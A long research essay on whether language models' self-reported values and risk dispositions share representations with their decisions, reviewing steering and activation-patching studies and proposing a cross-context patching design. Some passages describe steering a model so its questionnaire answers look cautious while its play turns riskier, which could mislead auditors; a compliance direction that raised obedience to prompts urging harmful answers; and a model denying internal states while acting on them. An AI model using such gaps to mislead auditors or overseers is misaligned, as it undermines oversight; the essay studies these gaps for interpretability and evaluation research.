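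But 15% of a large change can still be a real change in play. For a description of thrill-seeking, the vector had about 6% of the prompt's effect on self-report at the main strength, and only about 1% of its effect on play. At eight times the strength, the figures were 21% and 7%. So reading the description changed the model's play far more than adding the vector did, and the vector lost more of the effect on play than of the effect on self-report. Part of the separation may therefore come from how the researchers extracted the vector. (A prompt stays in view while the model decides, so the model could also be treating it as an instruction.)

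### Words about quantity

Only the task instructions affected both outputs, so they are the best candidates for a shared disposition. But one of them tells the model to "Flip as many cards as possible", so its vector might simply make the model give larger numbers. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve control vectors for surface features such as large quantities, numerals, rating formats and agreement with questionnaire items. One control vector, which contrasts "Always turn over many cards" with the same instruction for few cards, changed play in the card game about one and a half times as much as the vector for the instruction to take maximum risks.

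They then removed from each vector its components along all twelve controls. The task-instruction vectors kept 32% of their effect on play (95% interval 18 to 47%), or 14% with another way of averaging. This remaining effect did not exceed the random range at any strength tested. The own-choice vectors kept 74% of their effect on play, and the vectors that moved self-report kept about 65% of their effect on the questionnaires.

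This is good evidence that the instructions' effect on play depends heavily on quantity. It doesn't show how much of the effect is unrelated to risk, because in both games taking more risk means giving a larger number. Removing "many cards" may remove part of what boldness is in the card game, and Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that such cues may express part of the intended policy. They also argue that any surface feature they missed would make the remaining effect too large, so the true gap could only be wider. That overlooks the possibility that they removed too much, which would make the remaining effect too small. The reversed game, which asks how many cards to leave face down, would help here too, because taking more risk would mean giving a smaller number.

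### Own-choice vectors may describe the round

The own-choice vectors had the largest effects on play, and they provide most of the evidence that behaviour has its own representation. To build one, Kocielnik and colleagues showed the model 32 card rounds that differed in the number of loss cards and in the stakes. They ranked the rounds by how many cards the model expected to turn over, then took the difference between the means of the upper and lower halves.

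That contrast varies the round, not the player. Suppose the activation before the decision is roughly the sum of a disposition z, which stays the same because the model and prompt are the same, and a part r for how inviting the round looks. Then

v = mean(z + r in high-count rounds) − mean(z + r in low-count rounds) = mean(r, high) − mean(r, low)

The disposition cancels out of the vector, just as the task text cancelled out of Noël's framing vectors. Even a cautious person turns over more cards when the deck holds fewer losses, so a vector for "this is a good round" would change play without changing how cautious the model is. There would be no reason to expect it to change the answers to a personality questionnaire.

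The transfer results fit this explanation. Vectors built from one game kept, on average, only 7% of their effect in the other, though they should work in both if they encoded a willingness to take risks. One vector built from the balloon task moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. The weak balloon measure can't explain this failure to transfer, since the card score uses nearly all of the model's probability.

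If the vectors' failure to change self-reports shows that the model has separate dispositions for self-report and play, the same reasoning implies separate dispositions for cards and for balloons. The model may have nothing more general. Renato Frey and colleagues found in 2017 that people's scores on different risk tasks also correlate weakly with one another and with what they report. But if the vectors encode responses to particular rounds, their failure to change self-reports is little evidence about whether a disposition is shared. A better contrast would hold the round fixed and compare runs in which the model, perhaps under different personas, chose more or fewer cards.

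### What the removal tests add

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared the vectors' directions. Vectors that moved the same output tended to align, while those that moved different outputs were nearly at right angles. The researchers then removed from each vector any component along the families that moved the other output. Afterward, the task-instruction vectors had 97% of their original effect on play and 102% of their original effect on self-report, and the own-choice vectors had 92% of their original effect on play.

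These figures rule out the explanation that a small overlap with the self-report vectors caused the effects on play, but they don't show that the two kinds of vector act through different variables. The vectors hardly overlapped, so removing the overlap took away less than 1% of their length, and a vector that has barely changed should steer much as before. Vectors at right angles can also control the same behaviour, as in the two-coordinate network, so being perpendicular doesn't show that they reflect separate dispositions. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a search by Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alexander Turner that found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors, each of which made a model write code.

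A more demanding test removes a family's directions from the model's activations at every layer while another vector steers the model. The results were less clear. With the own-choice directions removed, the task instructions kept only 29% of their effect on self-report. This could mean that self-report and play depend on some of the same computation, though Kocielnik and colleagues do not interpret the result.

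They are cautious because removing directions can damage the model's ability to produce an answer. Removing the twelve surface-feature directions from the activations eliminated nearly all of the steering effect on self-report, whichever family the vector came from, while removing twelve random directions left the effect intact. But removing the surface-feature directions also shifted answers without any steering. So the strongest sign of shared processing and the strongest sign of separation both have plausible explanations that don't involve a disposition.

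### Steering statements and decisions in opposite directions

Finally, the researchers mixed a vector that moves play, B, with one that moves self-report, S:

v = (1 − β)B + βS, or v = (1 − β)B − βS

They scaled the result to a standard length and varied β from 0.3 to 0.7. With the plus sign, the two outputs moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With the minus sign, they moved in opposite directions in 77% (69 to 89% depending on the model). These figures leave out Qwen and OLMo on DOSPERT, where the self-report vectors had little effect or the opposite of the intended effect. Including them lowers the 77% to 70.5%.

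Someone with access to a model's activations could make its questionnaire answers cautious while making its behavior riskier, which would mislead an auditor who relied on the questionnaire. However, raising β from 0.3 to 0.7, which increased the rate of opposite movements from 66% to 87%, also cut the average effect on card play from 42.4 units to 8.8.

Kocielnik and colleagues compare these results with a simulation in which both vectors act through one shared direction. There, the mixture with the minus sign reduces to a single push whose sign depends on which vector is stronger, so both outputs always move together. The real models often behaved differently, which counts strongly against the simulated mechanism. But a shared variable need not be the only thing that affects the outputs. Suppose that

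stated boldness = z + x and boldness in play = z + r

where z is a shared disposition, x is a readiness to endorse bold descriptions, and r is how inviting the round looks. Write each vector as the change it makes to (z, x, r):

| Vector | Change to (z, x, r) | Stated boldness | Boldness in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| From descriptions | (0, 1, 0) | Rises | Unchanged |
| From own choices | (0, 0, 1) | Unchanged | Rises |
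| Own choices minus descriptions | (0, −1, 1) | Falls | Rises |
| Shared disposition | (1, 0, 0) | Rises | Rises |

The first two vectors are at right angles, so removing one from the other changes nothing. Mixing them can push statements and decisions in opposite directions. This network reproduces the main pattern of results even though it has a shared disposition, because neither method of building a vector found that disposition. The usual tests wrongly suggest separation here, just as they wrongly suggested a shared variable in the earlier two-coordinate network.

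Unlike the own-choice vectors, the description vectors have no obvious reason to miss z. If the model uses the same disposition to take risks in both settings, telling it to "Act as if you're someone who" goes skydiving without hesitation should affect that disposition. Most of the description vectors may have failed because they came from activations over neutral text, where the model had nothing to decide. The vector built from replies in character doesn't have that problem, but it also failed to change play. These failures are the study's best evidence for separation.

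Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's representations. The separate-representations account fits all their main results, but so does the different-readout account if each pathway adds something of its own, as x and r do above. A narrower form of the elicitation account also remains possible, because although the models received matched steering in both settings, each vector worked best on tests that resembled the material used to derive it. There is less for the correlated-variables account to explain, since only the task instructions moved both outputs, and they did so largely through quantity. The mixtures exclude only the account in which a single variable determines both outputs and every vector acts through it.

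### Values expressed with and without instructions

A vector taken from prompts can contain a tendency to obey prompts as well as the value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (first posted in 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) separates the two. It compares intrinsic expression, where a model shows a value in its reply without being told to, with prompted expression, where the system prompt tells the model to prioritise that value.

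The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots. The models replied to them once with an empty system prompt and once with an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply expressed the value. For each value, the researchers then calculated the difference of means between replies that expressed it and replies that did not. This gave an intrinsic vector from the replies with an empty system prompt and a prompted vector from the replies with the instruction.

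To find what the two vectors have in common, the study used singular value decomposition, which finds the axis that best captures both vectors and a second axis at right angles to it. For example, if the intrinsic vector is (2, 1) and the prompted vector is (2, −1), the shared axis is (1, 0), halfway between them, and their difference lies along (0, 1). The study calls (0, 1) the intrinsic-unique axis and (0, −1) the prompted-unique axis, so the two unique axes are opposite directions along the same line.

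For most of the steering tests, the researchers used a different split, which subtracts from one vector its projection onto the other. In the example, the intrinsic vector becomes

(2, 1) − 0.6 × (2, −1) = (0.8, 1.6)

The remainder is orthogonal to the prompted vector but still has a component of 0.8 along the shared axis, so any effect it has is not due solely to what is unique to intrinsic expression.

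These are the average changes in value scores for Qwen2.5 7B over ten values and five languages:

| Steering vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, minus projection onto prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, minus projection onto intrinsic | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted vector keeps 73% of its effect after the subtraction and the intrinsic vector keeps 27%. On free answers, both keep about half. The part unique to the prompted vector therefore contributes most when the model has to pick a rating.

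The component that distinguishes prompted vectors from intrinsic ones seems to be largely compliance. The difference between the two vectors points in a similar direction for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering along the average difference made models much more likely to follow system prompts that urged them to answer harmful requests. It also made them better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation, but helped little on strict formatting tasks that seemed beyond their abilities.

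The way the vectors were extracted probably explains this. In the prompted condition, every reply came after an instruction to prioritise a value, so the replies that expressed the value were also the ones that obeyed the instruction. A vector computed from the mean difference would therefore capture obedience as well as the value. If steering with such a vector changed both questionnaire answers and task behaviour, the common cause could be a general willingness to follow prompts.

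The intrinsic remainder produced more varied text than the prompted remainder, with 40% of two-word sequences being distinct compared with 20%. The shared part looks most like the value itself. Amplifying neurons aligned with the shared axis often raised value scores more than amplifying the unique neurons did. The shared axes for the ten values also roughly followed Schwartz's circle, unlike the difference axes. As with Abootorabi and colleagues' vectors, common topics in the underlying texts could have contributed to the circle.

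The vectors for intrinsic and prompted values both come from what models write, so the difference between them is not the difference between enacted and stated values. A reply that recommends ambition expresses achievement whether or not a system prompt asked for it. The tests also mostly concern expression: models rate portraits of people, rate how closely a reply matches their own thinking, or write advice about dilemmas that a judge then scores for the value. A component shared by two ways of expressing a value need not affect what the model does.

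In one partial exception, the researchers tried some of the vectors on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that record how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. Steering Qwen towards power increased both, and steering towards benevolence reduced both. So at least some vectors from expressed values can change decisions, unlike the trait descriptions in the risk study. The options in these games describe actions in words, so choosing one may be closer to expressing a value than naming a number of cards is. The researchers did not report whether the shared component or the unique ones produced the change, which would be the most important result here.

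### Acting on negative states while denying any

A model's statements about its own internal state can also differ from its actions. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether steering a model towards good or bad states affects its later choices. They built a vector for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) from short first-person passages that conveyed states such as contentment and relief, or distress and dread.

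In one experiment, a model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and describes each one six times. The researchers steer it only during its visits to one of the zones, then turn the steering off and ask which zone it would like to continue in. Models tended to choose the steered zone if the steering was positive and reject it if the steering was negative. But steering also changed the descriptions, so a model may have rejected a zone because it had just described flickering lights and terror there.

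Berg and Kaiser ruled out this explanation by having the model write all the descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again and steered only while it processed the passages about one zone. When the model made its choice, the words were the same in every condition, and only the key-value cache, where a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, differed. In one session with OLMo 2 32B, positive steering raised the odds of choosing the steered zone from about 6:1 to 34:1. The effect was clear in five of the seven models tested.

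The researchers also asked which zone the model would avoid, and the effect changed sign in all five models. If steering had only made a zone's name more likely to appear, it would have done so under both questions. Vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, generally had smaller effects. This is better evidence for a specific meaning than a comparison with random directions alone.

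The model's choices between the zones don't show that it is acting on a feeling of its own, because the vector seems to make a zone good or bad for anyone. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya was in the zones, and steered during her visits instead of the model's. In the three models tested, this moved the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits did. Steering also changed the model's prediction of where someone called Sam would go, although Sam had never visited either zone.

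In OLMo, the effect on these choices was almost absent before the model was trained as an assistant. It grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The valence vector hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between versions. A model can therefore represent something before that representation has much influence on its choices, which makes the different-readout account more plausible for values too.

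The clearest conflict between what OLMo said and what it did came from a test in which it could control the steering. The researchers told OLMo that they were applying an "adjustment" to its processing, without saying what the adjustment did, and gave it one tool to apply it and another to clear it. OLMo cleared the adjustment on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 21% at half strength, 7% for random directions, and 4 to 5% for positive steering. It did not show a similar tendency to apply positive steering, which it did in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no steering.

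In one transcript, OLMo wrote that it had no personal experiences and so could not say how the session was going for it, then cleared the negative steering in the same turn. Berg and Kaiser describe such denials as frequent but did not count them, so we don't know whether they become less common as negative steering gets stronger. Denials also appear in a transcript with positive steering and in turns with no steering, which suggests that they are a stock answer learned in training. If so, steering may change what the model does while barely changing what it says, whether or not the model can draw on the same state for both.

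The removal test also leaves out the control that made the zone experiment persuasive. Negative steering may have changed OLMo's earlier replies, which were still in the conversation when it chose a tool. A model might choose a tool called "reset" simply because it had already described a problem. Berg and Kaiser could repeat the test with fixed text and measure the log-odds of a denial at each steering strength, as Kocielnik and colleagues did with questionnaire answers. That would show whether the state also changes how likely the model is to say certain things about itself, even when the words it writes stay the same.

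## Activation patching between statements and decisions

Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo with a vector they had built, at strengths they had chosen, so the vector could have caused a mismatch between the model's denials and its actions. Activation patching avoids this problem because it inserts a state the model itself produced. A researcher could take an activation from a run in which the model describes itself as cautious, insert it into the card game, and check whether the model turns over fewer cards. The patch also keeps parts of the state that a single vector would miss.

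Patching activations from a statement into a decision is a more precise test than steering, because it shows whether the internal state behind the statement can play the same role in the decision. Steering shows only whether some intervention can change both outputs. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, similarly distinguishes imposing a change within one prompt from transferring a contrast that arises naturally between two prompts.

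Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no study that patches between value statements and decisions. Berg and Kaiser mention patching only as a possible extension of their work. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* reports the nearest result, that an axis derived from 175 value statements also shifted a model's judgments of sentiment. But that experiment used steering, not patching, and both tasks involved judging text. A study that patches between value statements and decisions would have to borrow methods from patching studies on other subjects, such as arithmetic, emotion and asking for help.

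### A cross-context design

The test needs four prompts:

| | Low caution | High caution |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Q_low | Q_high |
| Decision | T_low | T_high |

Each prompt introduces a character, then presents either a questionnaire item or the rules of the card game. The introductions should imply caution or daring without naming it, and they should use different details in the two contexts so that a patch can't succeed by carrying over a phrase. For example, the cautious character might read every contract twice in the statement prompt and leave spare keys with two neighbours in the decision prompt. The deck and the payoffs stay the same in T_low and T_high, so that differences in the game don't contribute to the contrast between characters.

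*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) matches the contexts even more closely. For each scenario, the researchers asked a model to judge as an observer what would be right, and separately to choose an action as the agent. Prompts like these would keep the situation fixed and change only whether the model judges or acts.

The patched token should play the same role in both contexts, such as the token that closes the user's message. Gilg and colleagues found that this token matters for choices. *StateSwap* (2026) instead adds a new token to the end of every prompt and swaps its state between different framings of multiple-choice questions.

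The patched token must come after the words that create the contrast. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) swapped states in both directions at every layer, with the ambiguous word at the same position in both sentences. One of their examples pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing". A swap at "bank" could change nothing, because the model processes text from left to right and the two sentences are identical up to that point.

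The token must also come after the questionnaire item or the rules. If both contexts opened with the same character description, the activations on that description would be identical. A patch there would transfer perfectly between statements and decisions, but only because both tasks follow the same text.

Researchers should choose the layer on separate data, since the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) scanned eight layers at three token positions on 128 questions, then fixed one layer for each of two positions and ran the test on 512 questions from another collection. David and Fomin instead fixed the same set of relative depths for every model in advance and reported the results at all of those depths.

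The main patch puts the cautious statement's state into the daring decision:

h (T_low) becomes h (Q_high)

If statements and decisions share a variable for caution, the model should now play more cautiously. The opposite patch, from Q_low into T_high, should make it bolder. The experiment also needs patches from decisions into statements, because the transfer may work in only one direction. For instance, a model might compute how it would play before it rates its own caution, but not use any self-description before it plays. The whole procedure has to be repeated over many framings, since one pair of wordings could produce almost any result.

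### Controls for a cross-context patch

A whole activation contains much more than caution. When it moves from a questionnaire into a card game, it brings the questionnaire with it and overwrites part of what the model knew about the game. These controls, all patched into T_low, help show which part of the state matters:

| Donor state | What it tests |
|---|---|
| High-caution decision | How much any patch at this location can do (the ceiling) |
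| Low-caution statement | The effect of importing a questionnaire state with the same level of caution |
| High-generosity statement | Whether any strongly expressed value has the same effect |
| Statement about another value, same answer letter | Whether the patch copies the answer |
| Noise of equal size | The effect of disturbing the activation |
| The recipient's own state | Whether the patching code works; nothing should change |

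*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why it is useful to test a donor prompt with the same content as the recipient. The study examined attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one head in Qwen2.5 7B looked like a good candidate for selecting the operation in clock-time arithmetic. Removing a group of five heads that included it damaged the answers, and restoring its original state repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved its state from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. A state from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the first increase does not show that the patch transferred addition.

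Patching from a text with mismatched content can help show what a patch transfers. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) patched activations from texts with explicit emotion words into vignettes that conveyed an emotion only through the situation. When both texts expressed the same emotion, 75 to 87.5% of patches succeeded at the best layers; when the emotions differed, 100% succeeded. Keeman concludes that the patch transfers a signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the emotion from the vignette. The same-emotion results alone would suggest that a representation of the specific emotion, such as grief, carries over between the two kinds of text.

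That conclusion depends on what counts as success, which Keeman defines inconsistently. The method section defines it as a shift towards the donor's emotion, but the interpretation only holds if success means better recognition of the recipient's emotion. For a patch from rage into grief, these are opposite outcomes, and a shift towards rage would be evidence that the patch does carry a specific emotion. The samples were small, with 8 same-emotion pairs and 17 different-emotion pairs. In experiments on values, researchers should report which answer the model gives after each patch, not only a success rate.

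### A hypothetical result

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the researchers measure the log-odds that the model makes a cautious choice in the card game. Without a patch, these are −1.0 for the low-caution prompt and +1.0 for the high-caution prompt. The researchers express each patch's effect as a share of this gap:

share = (patched − low) / (high − low)

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use the same formula to score patches on multiple-choice questions. The results for the low-caution decision prompt are:

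| Donor state | Log-odds of a cautious choice | Probability | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 27% | 0% |
| High-caution decision | +0.6 | 65% | 80% |
| High-caution statement | −0.2 | 45% | 40% |
| High-generosity statement | −0.9 | 29% | 5% |

The within-context patch recovers 80% of the gap, so the other 20% must depend on other tokens or layers. It would be unfair to expect a statement to do better than that. The generosity patch shows that about 5 points of any effect have nothing to do with caution. If a generosity patch from another decision prompt also recovers 5%, then

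net transfer = (40 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 0.47

Patching in the state behind a cautious statement therefore produces nearly half of the effect this location can have in making a decision cautious. This would be substantial evidence that statements and decisions share part of a representation, but a large part could still be specific to decisions.

Without the generosity control, the 40% would be hard to interpret. A patch that destroyed the information about caution would move the log-odds towards zero, which is halfway across the gap. It would also move the high-caution prompt towards zero from the other side, so shifts in both directions could result from damage. But the generosity state is just as foreign to the card game, and patching it in hardly changed the choice.

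Quirke counts a transfer only if the model's top answer changes. By that standard the hypothetical patch fails, since the model still makes the daring choice 55% of the time. The standard helps avoid reading too much into tiny shifts, but how hard it is to meet depends on where the recipient starts. A patch has to close half the gap to change the choice from −1.0, but a much smaller shift would be enough if the recipient started near zero. It makes sense to report both whether the top answer changes and how much of the gap the patch closes.

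An average of 0.47 could also mean that transfer is partial under every framing, or that it is complete under about half of them and absent under the rest. The ratio becomes unreliable when the ceiling is low. If the within-context patch recovered only 10% of the gap, the denominator would be 5 points, and small errors could change the ratio greatly.

### Predictions of the rival accounts

A whole-state patch cannot separate all the accounts of how statements relate to decisions. It also takes a narrower patch, which swaps only the part of the state that controls the statement:

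| Account | Whole statement state into a decision | Only the part that controls the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable, similar readouts | Near the ceiling | Changes the decision |
| Shared variable, different readouts | Near the ceiling, even if ratings and choices disagree | Changes the decision, unless the part belongs only to the rating's own pathway |
| Separate representations | No better than controls | No better than controls |
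| Correlated variables | Near the ceiling if the model computes both variables in both contexts | No better than controls |
| Elicitation | Strong under some framings and weak under others | Also varies with framing |

Under the different-readout account, patching can detect differences that comparing answers would miss. Suppose the moderately cautious and very cautious characters both rate themselves 5 out of 5. Their ratings don't distinguish them, but their activations may. If inserting those activations into the card game produces different numbers of cards, the variable was present but the rating scale didn't capture it. This test requires researchers to label donors by the prompt rather than the answer.

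Correlated variables are harder to detect because patching the whole state transfers both, as it would in the two-coordinate network. The researcher therefore has to use characters whose statements and decisions don't match to find the part of the state that controls statements, then swap only that part. Patching a subspace has its own problems, which researchers have long debated.

### What existing patching studies have tested

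Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ask nearly the right question, but about facts instead of values. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid in which it needed a key to open a door, and asked it about its surroundings in separate runs. In three cases they describe, the model chose a move even though it correctly reported that a wall blocked it.

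To find out what controlled its moves, they edited the activations of up to 12 tokens at the end of its reasoning. A probe on these activations predicted how firmly the model had settled on a move (a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning). The edits had much less success in changing the move to the intended one:

| Edit | Intended move |
|---|---|
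| Steering with a direction for the move | 3.6% |
| Steering with a random direction of equal size | 3.6% |
| Swapping a low-dimensional subspace with a donor's | 0% |
| Swapping the whole window with a donor's | 20.8% |

The whole-window patch changed the move in 25.0% of pairs, and in 20.8% the model switched to the donor's move. If the patch had only disrupted the model, the changes would probably have been spread more evenly over the three other directions, so the patch did carry some information about the move. However, the 20.8% figure is for the best layer tested. Transplanting text was far more effective. When the researchers transplanted most of the written reasoning from another decision, the model followed it in 68.9% of mismatched pairs.

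Okcu and colleagues rightly don't conclude that the model ignores these activations. They had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they could not show that their method would detect control over the model's behavior if it existed. They also chose the location because it showed how decided the model was, which is different from showing what it would decide.

In the study, both the donor and recipient runs were decisions. No activations were patched from a run in which the model correctly reported a wall into one in which it had to move, so the study did not test whether reports and moves share a representation. In a cross-context design that did test this, the study's whole-window patch would serve as the ceiling, meaning the largest effect to expect. With a ceiling of about 20%, a weaker transfer from statements would be hard to detect.

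You et al. had more success with patches between decisions. Their models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert for a score penalty. In some conditions, the penalty was so large that a correct expert answer scored less than the model's own wrong answer. At the highest penalty, all seven models in the main experiment still consulted the expert in 20.8 to 94.1% of trials.

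In three of these models, the researchers replaced an activation with one from the same question under a different cost or wording. They measured the effect on

margin = log P(consult) − log P(most likely answer)

and subtracted the effect of noise of equal size. They compared three models, two token positions, three changes of cost or wording and two sets of prompts, which makes 36 comparisons. A comparison passed only if patches in both directions moved the margin as predicted and remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Eighteen did. Since the researchers had fixed the locations on other questions, this is good evidence that the patched states influence the decision.

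The study patched activations at two locations. At the last token of the prompt, the model may already have made its choice, although the researchers excluded the final tenth of the layers. Patching at the number stating the cost reproduced the effect of introducing a cost in two of the three models, which is better evidence that those models use the cost itself. The study had no donor prompt with unrelated content, which a test of values would need.

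A model's architecture can also make a null result meaningless. In Gemma 4 E4B, one of their models, the last 18 of 42 layers reuse information that earlier layers stored about each token. Patching any token but the last at layer 23 or later therefore cannot have an effect, because later computation doesn't use that token's state.

The closest patching experiment on values is much weaker. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 scenarios that each offer two acceptable options, such as a more obedient and a more independent course of action. In a smaller study of open-weight models, they injected a difference-of-means vector from one model into another and counted how many choices changed. They call this patching, but it is closer to steering.

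The injections between models used only scenarios where the two models disagreed, which left 8 for one value axis and 9 for the other. They changed between 11 and 100% of choices. On the axis from sacred to secular values, a vector from the Russian model T-lite changed all 9 of Qwen3 8B's choices, while Qwen's vector changed 1 of T-lite's 9. The 95% intervals for these two results are wide, at 70 to 100% and 2 to 44%.

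The asymmetry is statistically clear, but it is probably weak evidence about a common value direction. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.006, so T-lite's vector didn't work by pointing the same way as Qwen's. Qwen may simply be easy to push into the other answer. Didenko and colleagues did not test the vectors on unrelated scenarios. The independent or secular answer was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify its position, and their main run kept the options in a fixed order. A vector that separates the two kinds of answer might therefore mostly encode a preference for the second option. In three of the four main models, the vectors were most effective at or near the first layer, before the model could have worked out much about the scenario.

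In some of the scenarios, the model judges another person's behaviour, and in others it acts as an agent. The 20 models tested chose the independent or secular option 79.7% of the time when judging but only 57.3% when acting. A better experiment would use these scenarios to patch a single model's activations from judgments into actions, with the option order shuffled. This would come close to the missing test of patching between statements and decisions.

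### Copied answers, unnatural states and backup pathways

A cross-context patch may succeed because it copies an answer. If a cautious statement and a cautious decision both end in "B", patching in a state that contains only "B" will appear to transfer caution. Wong and colleagues used probes on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B to study when this can happen. In the middle layers, the probes could identify the winning option as soon as the model had read the last option. When the researchers reassigned the letters but kept the options in place, these probes still found the winning option but no longer its letter. The letter became readable only in late layers, close to the point where the model answers. The models seem to choose the content first and then attach a letter to it.

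A patch in the middle layers, just after the last option, should therefore carry less information about the letter than one near the answer. But Wong and colleagues' test kept the options in the same order, so the early state may represent "the second option" rather than what that option says. Researchers would need to shuffle the order as well. The caution example has a further safeguard because its two scales run in opposite directions. A copied high number would make the model play more boldly, while transferred caution would make it play less boldly.

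Another objection is that the patched state is unnatural, because the model never produced the questionnaire state and the card game together. Researchers can patch in noise of equal size or donors with the wrong value to help show whether this unusual combination causes the effect. They can also check that the model still gives valid answers. David and Fomin inserted donor activations without rescaling them, and a donor much larger than the state it replaces could have an effect simply because of its size.

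A gentler version transfers only the contrast:

h (T_low) becomes h (T_low) + h (Q_high) − h (Q_low)

Adding a vector from a single pair of prompts, instead of overwriting the activation, preserves the model's information about the game. But this is a form of steering, and it loses the main advantage of patching, which is that the model produced the inserted state itself. If both methods gave similar results, neither the overwritten information nor the added vector would be likely to explain them.

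Backup pathways create the opposite risk, that a patch fails even though the variable is shared. The description of the daring character is still in the recipient's prompt, and later layers can read it again after the patch. An unchanged output therefore doesn't always mean that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere, although *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, interprets it that way. Quirke's positive control shows how strong the prompt's effect can be. A vector that represents a task raised the success rate from 26.7 to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but it never succeeded when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite task.

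Researchers can reduce the problem by using a recipient with no character description, or by patching several layers and tokens at once. *When Every Choice Is Correct* also holds chosen later parts of the network at the outputs they would have produced without the patch. These parts then can't compensate for the patch, although their outputs still contain information about the original prompt. A backup pathway should weaken both the within-context patch and the statement patch, so it is a less likely explanation if the within-context ceiling is high and the statement patch has no effect.

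Even a convincing patching failure may apply to only one model. Quirke trained three small networks on the same addition and subtraction task, starting from different random weights. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one developed a strong, compact state that could carry the operation from one prompt to another.

### Subspace illusions and causal abstraction

Distinguishing one shared variable from two correlated ones requires patching only part of an activation, and a partial patch can mislead in ways that a whole-state patch cannot. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that swapping a subspace can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

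A small example shows how this happens. Let an activation have coordinates u and w. In normal runs, u is +1 for cautious characters and −1 for daring ones, but no later part of the network reads it. Coordinate w is always 0, although raising it would make the decision cautious. The donor is (1, 0) and the recipient is (−1, 0). Now swap only the component along v = (1, 1)/√2:

h becomes h + ((h (donor) − h)·v)v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

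The patch raises w to 1, and the decision becomes cautious. But w was 0 in both runs, so it cannot explain why the model normally treats the two characters differently. Swapping the whole state gives (1, 0) and leaves the decision unchanged. It is therefore a warning sign when a subspace patch has more effect than a whole-state patch at the same place.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The reply is reasonable because, whenever later weights ignore some directions, a good vector may have both a part that they ignore and a part that they read. Finding both parts therefore doesn't discredit the vector, but researchers still need to check each particular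 subspace. For caution, they could test whether the part that later layers read differs between cautious and daring characters in ordinary runs, a test that w in the example would fail.

Causal abstraction is a formal way to say that a network implements a simpler algorithm. Here, the algorithm might compute one variable for caution and use it for both ratings and choices. Researchers look for a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, then copy the part of the activation that corresponds to caution from one run into another. If the network's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's would across many of these tests, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

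The strength of this conclusion depends on which maps researchers allow. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm. They even achieved a perfect score with randomly initialised language models, which could not do the task. If every prompt produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can itself perform the computation that researchers credit to the model. It can identify the prompt, compute the answer that the algorithm requires, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer.

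A linear map has much less freedom to do this, so a match is more informative, but it may miss a value that the model represents nonlinearly. To allow for such values, researchers could fit a nonlinear map on some framings, test it on others, and repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. If the random copy also appeared to share a caution variable between its ratings and its card counts, the match would not be evidence about what the trained model had learned.
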